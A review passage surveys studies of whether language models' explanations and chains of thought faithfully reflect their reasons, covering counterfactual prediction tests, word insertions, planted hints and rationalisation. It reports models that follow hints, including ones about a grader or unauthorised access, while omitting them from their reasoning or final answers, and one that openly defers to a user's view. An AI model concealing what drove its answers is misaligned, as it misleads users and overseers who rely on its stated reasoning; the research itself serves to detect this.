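Studies from 2026 mostly avoid this problem by asking about a different input. In this method, called counterfactual simulation, the observer sees a question with the model's answer and explanation, then predicts how the model will answer a related question. The explanation can state the first answer without giving away the second.

To test whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer to a new question, the new question has to be close to the one the model explained. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. That explanation isn't enough to predict whether the model would say a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, because it doesn't give the weight of a dollar bill.

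In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) paired similar real records from seven datasets. Models had to predict, for example, whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will resign, or decide whom a self-driving car should spare. In six of the datasets, the paired records differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. If a model changes its answer when only the patient's age changes, its explanation should have mentioned age.

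They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five language models as observers, four of which were also among the 18. In the comparison without explanations, observers still saw the model's first answer. Explanations raised their accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Because a high starting accuracy leaves less to gain, the researchers also computed

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

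For Gemma 3 4B, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%, which is 36.5% of the possible improvement. Across the models, this share ranged from 11% to 36.5%.

The averages include some failures. On the self-driving dilemmas, the normalised gain was only 6%, and explanations from every Gemma 3 model made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

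Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it, and they report rates of roughly 5% to 15%. That label may be too harsh for some of these explanations, because the definition includes cases where all five observers would have been wrong without the explanation too.

### People and model judges

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had both people and models make the predictions. The questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Language models rewrote some questions freely. Others were changed in a controlled way, for example by replacing "all" with "some", swapping a key term for a related one, or adding background facts.

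Twenty-eight participants predicted GPT-4's answers to the altered questions, first without its explanation and then with it. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance.

The participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question. One participant read an explanation that mentioned a programme giving free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and worked out that few students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations distracted participants with a persuasive detail. After reading a comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that the model would judge police officers' work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

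Model judges gained far more, about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Some of this gain may come from the judges guessing more often when given explanations. They could decline to predict, and without explanations the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, which suggests that declining counted as an error. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, little better than chance. Its gains are therefore poor evidence of how much a human reader would learn.

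### Written reasons and highlighted evidence

Other explanations may be more useful than the one a model writes when asked to justify itself. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared models' own rationales with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most affect the output. Hong and Roth altered parts of a passage to see which ones changed a model's answer. They then put the most influential part into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", so that attributions had the same form as written rationales.

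The material was 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. GPT-5 mini predicted the second answers of three small models. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

| Explanation | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
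| Most influential sentence plus its key words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, reworded fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word or words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluent wording did not help. Quoting a whole sentence helped much more than naming isolated words, which is consistent with Tan's and Abzianidze's complaint that highlighting words does not show how they bear on the answer.

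The advantage of chain of thought may not hold in other settings. Mayne and colleagues found that for Qwen 3 models, the short explanation given to the user was more useful than the chain of thought, which was over five times as long.

It may also come partly from a new form of leakage. In one example where the chain of thought helped, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought includes a statement that the passage does not mention that office, which already answers the question. Two questions about one passage can easily overlap, and a chain of thought that discusses more of the passage is more likely to cover both.

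### Training models to be predictable

If prediction measures the quality of an explanation, it can also serve as a reward. Hase and colleagues tried this in 2020, with a reward that rose when the observer could predict the answer from the input and explanation and fell when the explanation alone was enough:

r = α × p(answer | x, e) − (1 − α) × p(answer | e)

Here p is the probability the observer gives to the model's answer, and α balances the two aims. The more stable of two training methods improved LAS significantly in only one of four tests, raising the worst system's score on SNLI from −15.83 to −10.08.

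Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied the idea to much larger models and to pairs of inputs. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. The model answers both inputs, writing a chain of thought for each.
2. An observer reads the first input with its chain and answer, and predicts the second answer.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its chain, up to ten times, until the observer predicts correctly.
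4. Training makes the chains that led to correct predictions more likely and the others less likely.

In one version, the first input contains a planted cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and the second input is the same without the cue. A chain of thought is useful here if it shows whether the cue changed the answer. The training discourages the model from concealing that it followed a cue, but not from following one. After training, gpt-oss-120b reasoned that eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the answer the user had suggested.

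On SNLI, the share of cue-influenced answers that an observer could detect rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A score combining detection and false alarms improved by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. The score improved much less for cues against an answer, from 53% to 57% in a test with Qwen3 235B.

In the other version, a language model wrote varied related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least", and accuracy rose by only about 2 points. To see how much the reasoning contributed, Hase and Potts compared this observer with one that saw only the model's first answer. On SNLI, seeing the reasoning added 1.5 points to accuracy before training and 2.4 after. On two of the four datasets, predictions improved because the model's answers had become more consistent, not because its reasoning had become more informative.

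The same kind of reward can train a model to describe its general habits. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had a language model state rules for when it would refuse a request, and rewarded rules that matched what it did. After this training, a separate model that used the rules to predict refusals was right 92% of the time, up from 36%. The method can also change the model's behaviour to fit its rules, so a match does not by itself show that the model has learned to describe itself better.

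### Observers that solve the task themselves

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) questions whether language models acting as observers use explanations much at all. The observers predicted the output of text classifiers that sort, for example, biographies by profession or comments by emotion. Each observer first saw 20 texts with the classifier's answers and, in some conditions, explanations of those answers. It then predicted the classifier's answers to 20 new texts, shown without explanations.

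The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. An observer that ignored the classifier and always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%. But observers given only the task description and class names, without examples or explanations, scored above 70% on several datasets. They must have given the same wrong label as the classifier on at least 40% of its errors, perhaps because the same ambiguous texts misled both.

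Explanations only slightly improved the predictions of three of the four observers, and the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did not follow this pattern. The content of the explanations made little difference. For a classifier that separated dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another with "professor" and "faculty", yet observers averaged 71.2% with both. On film reviews, observers gave the correct label almost every time, whatever the classifier had predicted. Telling them explicitly to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse.

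Hiding the class names, so that the observer has to predict "Class 1" or "Class 2", prevents the observer from solving the task directly, but Poché and colleagues show that it brings back label leakage. They wrote explanations that gave only the name of the predicted class, so that an observer could learn that Class 0 meant "surgeon". These explanations beat every real explanation method they tested.

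They propose that observers rely mainly on prior knowledge of the task, but acknowledge that their results do not prove that observers do not use the explanations. None of their observers had more than 15 billion parameters or reasoned before answering. Explanations also helped more when the classes were hard to tell apart, as with anger and annoyance.

### Which results the objection reaches

The studies by Mayne and colleagues and by Hong and Roth both compared each observer with and without explanations, so the observer's ability to solve the task cannot by itself explain the gains. An observer that can solve the task does well in both conditions and has less to gain, which if anything makes useful explanations look less useful. Consistent with this, the two strongest observers in Mayne and colleagues' tests gained about 5 points and the other three gained 11 to 12, and Hong and Roth's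 stronger judge gained half as much as the weaker one.

What the comparison cannot rule out is that an explanation helps the observer with the task and not with the model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain in each case:

| Model family to predict | With its own explanations | With another family's explanations |
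|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better than another model's in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But 88% to 95% of the gain remained when the explanation came from a different model, so most of the gain does not depend on self-knowledge. That part of the gain may still be genuine, because models that learned from similar text may weigh age or cholesterol in similar ways, and one model's explanation may therefore also describe another's criteria.

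Some of the gain also came from correcting a bias in the observers. Without an explanation, they expected the model's answer to change in 17% to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same, compared with 12% to 20% when they had one. An explanation could have this effect by reminding the observer of the reasons for the first answer, even if it did not describe how the model had reached that answer.

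In the question-answering study, Llama 3's chains of thought added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama 3, and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that also applied to the other models.

The objection hardly applies to the results with planted cues. An observer who solves the question still does not know whether a professor's opinion changed the model's answer, and observers who saw only the answer did not improve during training. In the version with varied questions, Hase and Potts selected questions on which the model and the observer disagreed about the correct answer, so solving them should not have helped either. That version is therefore a stricter test, and the reasoning helped very little in it.

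*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) also made the observer's own knowledge of the task less useful, by studying unexpected behaviour, mostly in real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function "randomNum" in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 attempts. Observers had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. The wrong options were hard to dismiss because they were also edits that an investigator had thought worth trying.

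Karvonen and colleagues gave some observers tools that describe what a model's internal activity represents. These observers predicted the model's behaviour no better than observers who saw only the conversation. When an edit did change the behaviour, one tool's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The researchers also trained models to explain their own behaviour, with mixed results. The tools' failure does not contradict the gains that Mayne and colleagues found, because the model did not write the tools' descriptions as explanations. But behaviour in real conversations may be harder to explain than a prediction about a patient. A patient record lists a few features that any explanation is likely to mention, whereas the cause in a conversation may be a detail, such as a variable's name, that an explanation could easily leave out.

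## Intervention tests: whether the stated reasons produced the answer

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers even if the stated reasons did not produce them. Researchers use intervention tests to look for the actual cause. They change something, usually in the input, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, they check whether the new explanation mentions the change. Nobody can list all of a neural network's real reasons for an answer, but in these tests the researchers know at least one because they introduced it.

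### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues developed a test of this kind for written explanations in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." A model labelled the pair neutral and generated the explanation "Not all men are tall."

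The researchers then inserted the word "blue" into the hypothesis, making it "A tall person in a blue suit." The model changed its label to contradiction, which is reasonable because the suit in the premise is black. But its new explanation was "A man is not a tall person." This explanation counts as unfaithful because it doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the label.

In general, let f(x) be the model's answer to the original input x. Inserting the words W produces a new input x′, and the model explains its new answer with e′. The explanation fails the test if

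f(x′) ≠ f(x), and no word of W appears in e′.

To find words that change an answer, the researchers trained a network to fill gaps in a text so that the text would fit a chosen label. They also inserted random adjectives and adverbs. They tried up to 16 insertions per item with each method, and an item counted against the model if any insertion changed the answer without appearing in the explanation.

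The worst result came from a system that explained CoS-E questions before answering them. Insertions changed its answer to 67.45% of the questions, and for 87.54% of those the explanation omitted the inserted word, so the test found this failure on 59.04% of all questions. The highest corresponding figure on e-SNLI was 37.04%. These numbers are dated because all the systems used a small version of T5. They also depend on the size of the search, since trying more words would have uncovered more failures.

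Even a failure is open to some doubt, because an inserted word can act indirectly, for example by making the model rely more on another part of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues assume that this is rare and argue that an explanation should mention the word anyway.

A pass proves much less, because it shows only that the explanation contains the word, not that it describes the word's effect correctly. It also doesn't show the reasons for the original answer. If no insertion changes the answer, the search may have missed the words that would change it.

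### Turning the explanation back into an input

Atanasova and colleagues' other test checks whether the model gives the same answer when its input contains only the reasons from its explanation. In one pair, the premise describes people standing and talking outside a building, and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going into work. The model labelled the pair neutral and generated the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat."

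Many explanations in e-SNLI follow templates like this one, so a program can turn them into new premise-hypothesis pairs. Here the premise becomes "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat." The model labelled this pair as entailment, meaning that people who are talking are having a chat, so the stated reason cannot be why it labelled the original pair neutral. A better reason for that label is that the original premise does not mention going into work.

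The program could build new pairs for only 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI test items, because both halves of the template had to be sentences with a subject and a verb. Depending on the system, the label changed in about 17% to 24% of the new pairs, or 8% to 10% of all test items.

This test assumes that an explanation contains everything needed for the answer, but often it doesn't. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, a network given only the human explanations in CoS-E version 1.11 answered 68.63% of the questions correctly, while one also given the questions reached 80.84%. For e-SNLI the difference was only one point, but those networks could use template wording that gives away the label, which the reconstructed pairs lack. A label may therefore change because the explanation relied on a detail of the original pair, even if it described the model's reasons accurately.

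*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* describes a test that keeps more of the original text by rewriting the hypothesis according to the explanation. If the hypothesis is "The dog is barking at the girl" and the explanation is "The dog is an animal", the new hypothesis is "The animal is barking at the girl". A model that labels the first hypothesis as entailed should label the second as entailed too. A pass shows that the model's labels are consistent with the explanation, but a model can treat dogs as animals without having used that fact to choose its first label.

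### Why a long explanation can pass

Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, repeated the word-insertion test on four newer models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters. When an inserted word changed the answer, the explanation omitted the word 54.81% of the time. The corresponding figure above is 87.54%, because the 59.04% also counts questions whose answer never changed. The researchers then gave each model a list of the five input words that had most influenced its answer, as estimated from its attention weights, and asked it to revise its explanation. After three rounds, the omission rate fell to 36.02%.

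The test cannot show whether the revised explanations are more faithful or just name more words. A model that repeated its whole input as an explanation would never omit an inserted word, so it would get a perfect score without revealing anything about its reasons.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, examined this problem in 75 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. They made 20,000 insertions of random adjectives and adverbs in each of three datasets and kept the 5% that sounded most natural. The datasets were e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE, in which a model has to pick the sentence that violates common sense.

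Two e-SNLI examples come from Qwen 2.5 72B. In one, a teacher warns her students to be quiet in a museum, and the hypothesis is that she wants them to enjoy the trip. When the researchers added "exultantly" before "enjoy", the label changed from neutral to contradiction, and the explanation mentioned the word. In the other, an older man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that he is outdoors. Describing the building as "greyish" changed the label from neutral to entailment. The explanation said that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, but the man was already sweeping the ground before the change.

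Siegel and colleagues also count the inserted words that made no difference, in order to penalise explanations that mention everything. Let h be the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention, and m the share of other inserted words that they mention. The original test measures only h. A model that repeats its input as its explanation has an h of 100%, but its m is also 100%, so its mentions don't indicate which words changed the answer.

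One of their measures is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts, whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it:

φ = √k (h − m) / √[(hk + m)((1 − h)k + 1 − m)]

Here k is the number of insertions that changed the answer divided by the number that did not. An earlier version of the measure used the size of the change in the model's probabilities, which developers of commercial models do not always disclose. The simpler version gives nearly the same results.

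Because k is in the formula, the score depends on how often insertions change answers. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| Explanations | h | m | φ if 1.4% of insertions change the answer | φ if half do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 30% | 5% | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Comprehensive | 80% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Concise explanations score higher when changes are rare, because unnecessary mentions then lower the score more than omissions do, and they score lower when changes are common. The 1.4% rate is realistic: it is the rate for Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE, where concise explanations did score higher.

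Their other measure, F-AUROC, avoids this. The researchers ask for explanations of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, plot h against m for each, and compute the area under the curve. The area ranges from 0.5, when mentions are uninformative, to 1. The two rows in the table would together give 0.74, no matter how rare the changes were. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model could still raise its score by mentioning only adjectives and adverbs.

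On every measure, models with higher task accuracy were also more faithful, and larger models were more faithful than smaller ones in the same family. F-AUROC was the measure most closely related to accuracy.

This may be partly because different words change the answers of strong and weak models. An accurate model should change its answer mainly when the new word matters, and a sensible explanation would mention such a word anyway. A weaker model is more likely to change its answer because of a word like "greyish", which no sensible explanation would include. Siegel and colleagues warn that their tasks involve ordinary common sense, where a good model has little reason to give a false account. The trend may not hold when people would disapprove of the model's real reasons.

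### Planting a hint

Siegel and colleagues distinguish two meanings of faithfulness. A text is faithful in the explanatory sense if it accurately describes what led to the answer, and in the causal sense if the answer depends on it. An explanation written after the answer can be faithful only in the explanatory sense, but a chain of thought can be faithful in both.

The usual test for a chain of thought checks whether the stated reasons explain the model's answer. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as the professor's opinion that Hase and Potts added. If the model switches to the suggested answer, its reasoning should mention the hint.

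Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the five kinds of written hint made models switch to that answer in about a third of the runs.

Young counted acknowledgments in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched for telltale phrases, such as "professor", and three language models judged the cases where it found none.

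| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt mark this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
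| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Overall, 69.7% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint by the first count and 82.6% by the second. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the two counts differed by 43 percentage points, because the texts almost always mentioned the professor but often didn't make clear that the opinion had decided the answer.

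By the first count, individual models' rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%. Young notes that an earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found 39% for the same model and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's hints were more explicit, and the judges may have used different standards, so the gap does not show that DeepSeek-R1 improved.

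Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. Young ran each question once with each hint and once without, and a model's answer can change just because the prompt is worded differently. A sixth kind of hint, which only reordered the options, produced 186 switches. If chance accounted for a similar number with each written hint, it would explain over a quarter of the switches in the first row of the table but only about 6% of those in the last. The low rate in the first row may therefore partly reflect cases where the hint had no effect, so the model had nothing to acknowledge.

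Unlike Siegel and colleagues, Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and its score. Both results could be right, because the tests differ. Siegel and colleagues inserted adjectives that became part of the question, so a capable model has good reason to use and discuss them. Young's hints came from outside the question and always pointed to a wrong answer.

Young also searched for hint-related words separately in the reasoning and in the final answer shown to the user. On average, these words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt told models to select exactly one answer, and a model that replies with little more than a letter omits all its reasons, not just the hint. Whatever the cause, a user who sees only the final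 answer usually won't learn that a hint influenced it.

### Rationalisation without a hint

Hints are artificial, so a model might behave better on ordinary questions. To test this, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, collected 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that each compare two things. The questions in a pair differ only in the order of the two things, so the correct answer to one is yes and to the other no.

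One pair of questions concerns the Ajay River, in India, and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no, on the grounds that a place in the northern hemisphere cannot be south of one in the southern hemisphere. The same reasoning would have led to yes when the model was asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, but it again answered no, this time on the grounds that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%.

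The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

Among 15 leading models of 2024 and 2025, GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 0.04% (two pairs) when it could reason for up to 1,024 tokens, and slightly higher with a limit of 64,000 tokens. With the higher limit, it invented reasons for a yes or a no on some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

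These rates are far lower than the omission rates in hint tests, but the hint studies count only cases where the hint appeared to work, while Arcuschin and colleagues count all pairs and require a strong, systematic contradiction.

The cause of the contradictions is also less certain. The model may lean towards an answer first and then find reasons for it, or the order of the names may change which facts it recalls. Arcuschin and colleagues favour the first explanation, though they do not regard the direction of causation as settled. They found that models sometimes altered a fact in only one version of a question, and that the models' internal activity partly revealed the leaning before the reasoning began.

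### Whether an omission makes the reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to drawing conclusions about faithfulness from hint tests. A neural network's computation uses many parts at once, and a few sentences can report only some of it. They think a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false.

They ran the hint test on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that at least 80% of the relevant chains did not acknowledge the hint. They then applied two other tests to those chains. In the first, the whole chain is replaced with three dots, and it counts as faithful if the answer changes. Kumar and Talukdar had similarly swapped NILE's explanations to see whether its labels depended on them. In the second, the model is trained to unlearn individual steps of the chain, and the chain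 counts as faithful if unlearning any step changes the answer the model gives without a chain.

In many settings, over 20% of the chains passed the three-dots test, and up to 60% passed in one. With larger models, the highest pass rate was 72%. At least half of the chains that the unlearning test could assess passed it for Llama 3.2 3B, but fewer did for Gemma 3 4B.

These results show that the chains affected the answers. That is faithfulness in the causal sense, while the hint test measures faithfulness in the explanatory sense. If a model follows a professor's hint and writes a misleading argument for the suggested answer, that argument may well affect the final choice. It would then pass the three-dots test and still conceal why the model argued for that answer.

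### What repeated sampling shows

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They sampled 128 responses per question and kept the n responses that switched to the suggested answer. If c of these acknowledge the hint, the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen responses does so is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

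With the professor hint, this probability reached about 90% at k = 16 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. It hardly rose for any of the three with two subtler hints, one in formatting tags and one that marked answers with black squares.

The 90% is weaker evidence than it appears. If every response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be

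1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A model that omits the hint 87% of the time could reach the same score, and a user who reads one of its responses would usually not learn about the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava recognise that the measure might just pick out lucky responses. They argue that luck should produce similar growth for every kind of hint, whereas the curves for the subtler hints were nearly flat. But a very low chance of a mention would also produce a nearly flat curve. If each response had a 0.1% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be only about 1.6%. The experiment shows that Gemma can sometimes mention the professor, but not that the responses without a mention were merely abbreviated.

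### How an unmentioned hint acts through the text

A hint can affect an answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava separated these routes with causal mediation analysis. Let x be the question and c the chain of thought the model writes for it. Let x_h be the question with the hint and c_h the chain the model writes in response, and let p be the probability of the suggested answer. Averaged over questions, the two effects are:

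Direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

Indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint but keep the original reasoning. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the hint but keep the altered reasoning it produced. Suppose the suggested answer has a probability of 10% with neither the hint nor the altered reasoning, 40% with only the hint, and 30% with only the altered reasoning. The direct effect is then 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 20.

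With the professor hint, the indirect effect, through the reasoning, was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the chains did not mention the hint. The tags, which state the answer, had a mostly direct effect, while the black squares influenced the answer more through the reasoning.

The language model used to judge whether chains acknowledged the hint detected only 31% of the real acknowledgments, and only 36% of those it flagged were real. For the three-dots and unlearning tests, the researchers repeated the analysis using only chains with none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

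In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced the indirect route sentence by sentence. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 40 questions on which a professor's hint made the suggested wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. They had run each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, so these effects are unlikely to be due to chance. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it.

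They then gave the model the question without the hint, along with the first sentence of that chain, and had it complete the reasoning 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of completions ending in the suggested answer usually rose gradually as the model received more of the chain, with no single sentence responsible for the increase. Across their hinted chains, "Wait", which often marks a second look at an earlier step, appeared 30% less often.

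Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint slightly changes which facts the model recalls and whether it reconsiders, and these small changes add up. The written reasoning therefore does help produce the answer, but a reader would see only reasonable-looking steps, with no sign that the hint had influenced them.

### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer unless someone verifies it by other means, but they support its continued use for communication and monitoring.

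In their account, a faithful explanation identifies the causally important factors and describes correctly how they led to the answer. It does not have to report every internal computation. They list four requirements:

- Causal relevance: changing a stated step would affect the conclusion.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion really comes from the stated reasoning.
- Completeness: the explanation includes every critical cause.
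- Soundness: the reasoning meets the appropriate standards, such as those of logic.

Soundness fits poorly with the others because an accurate report of bad reasoning would be faithful but unsound. Barez and colleagues accept that a model can reason badly.

Researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table of approximate sums with a separate calculation. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. This is strong evidence that the model described its own process falsely, but it gave the description after answering, so the description is not a chain of thought.

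Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument depended on the chain reflecting the model's actual computation. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, the figure was 40%.

In response to Zaman and Srivastava, they accept that hint tests can overstate the problem but argue that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. This is a sound reason for caution in medicine, but it does not settle whether a chain that omits a hint is unfaithful or only incomplete.

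Barez and colleagues discuss the counterargument that a model may need to write out intermediate steps to solve hard tasks, which would make the text part of the computation. They accept that this may hold for some tasks and suggest judging faithfulness task by task. The argument applies little to ordinary NLI items, which often depend on a single fact.

### Whether the tests suit the explanations

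Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper from July 2026, question the tests themselves. They argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations, meaning explanations that a language model writes for its own answers. They give three main reasons:

- A model can give different answers and explanations each time it receives the same input.
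- Trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can change the answer.
- A model may ignore the altered input and answer from what it learned in training, or respond oddly because the altered text is unnatural.

Better experiments can address some of these problems. Macar and colleagues ran each question 100 times, and Siegel and colleagues discarded unnatural insertions. Researchers can also measure how often an irrelevant edit changes the answer and compare that rate with the intervention's effect. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves recommend accounting for such variation. Their objections weaken results from single runs much more than results from repeated runs.

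The third objection can count in a test's favour. If an explanation attributes an answer to certain words, but removing them does not change the answer, the explanation was probably wrong, as Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say.

Some researchers propose judging explanations by whether they help people make better decisions, as well as by whether they are faithful. For example, a doctor might use a model's arguments for and against several diagnoses without treating them as a record of how the model works. The researchers keep faithfulness as a criterion because they consider it unsafe to act on an unfaithful explanation. The doctor's case does not quite fit that rule, since a doctor can check a medical argument without knowing whether it led the model to favour a diagnosis.

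### Disputes about definition and disputes about fact

Zaman and Srivastava could agree with Barez and colleagues on every fact about a case and still describe it differently. Suppose a professor's hint changed a model's answer, partly by influencing the chain of thought, but the chain did not mention the hint. Barez and colleagues would call the chain unfaithful because it omits a critical cause. Zaman and Srivastava would say that it may be faithful but incomplete. The choice between these descriptions depends on the purpose of the explanation, and no experiment can settle it. The hint matters to someone auditing a model for undue deference to experts, but not to someone checking whether the argument is correct.

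Results also depend on how acknowledgment is defined. With the professor hint, Young's result was 54% if the reasoning had to depend on the hint and 97% if it could just mention it. Similarly, if removing a comma changes a label, the comma was a cause, but few people would expect an explanation to mention it.

Results so far vary with the model and the hint, both in how often a hint changes an answer and in how much of its effect passes through the text. Barez and colleagues see no clear evidence that larger models give more faithful explanations rather than just more plausible ones. Siegel and colleagues' results provide such evidence for common-sense tasks, but they do not extend to cases where a model has an incentive to conceal the basis for its answer.

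The most basic factual dispute is whether models can report on their own processes at all. Herrewijnen and colleagues say models have no access to those processes. But Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own explanations, which is hard to account for unless models have some information about themselves that other models could not work out.
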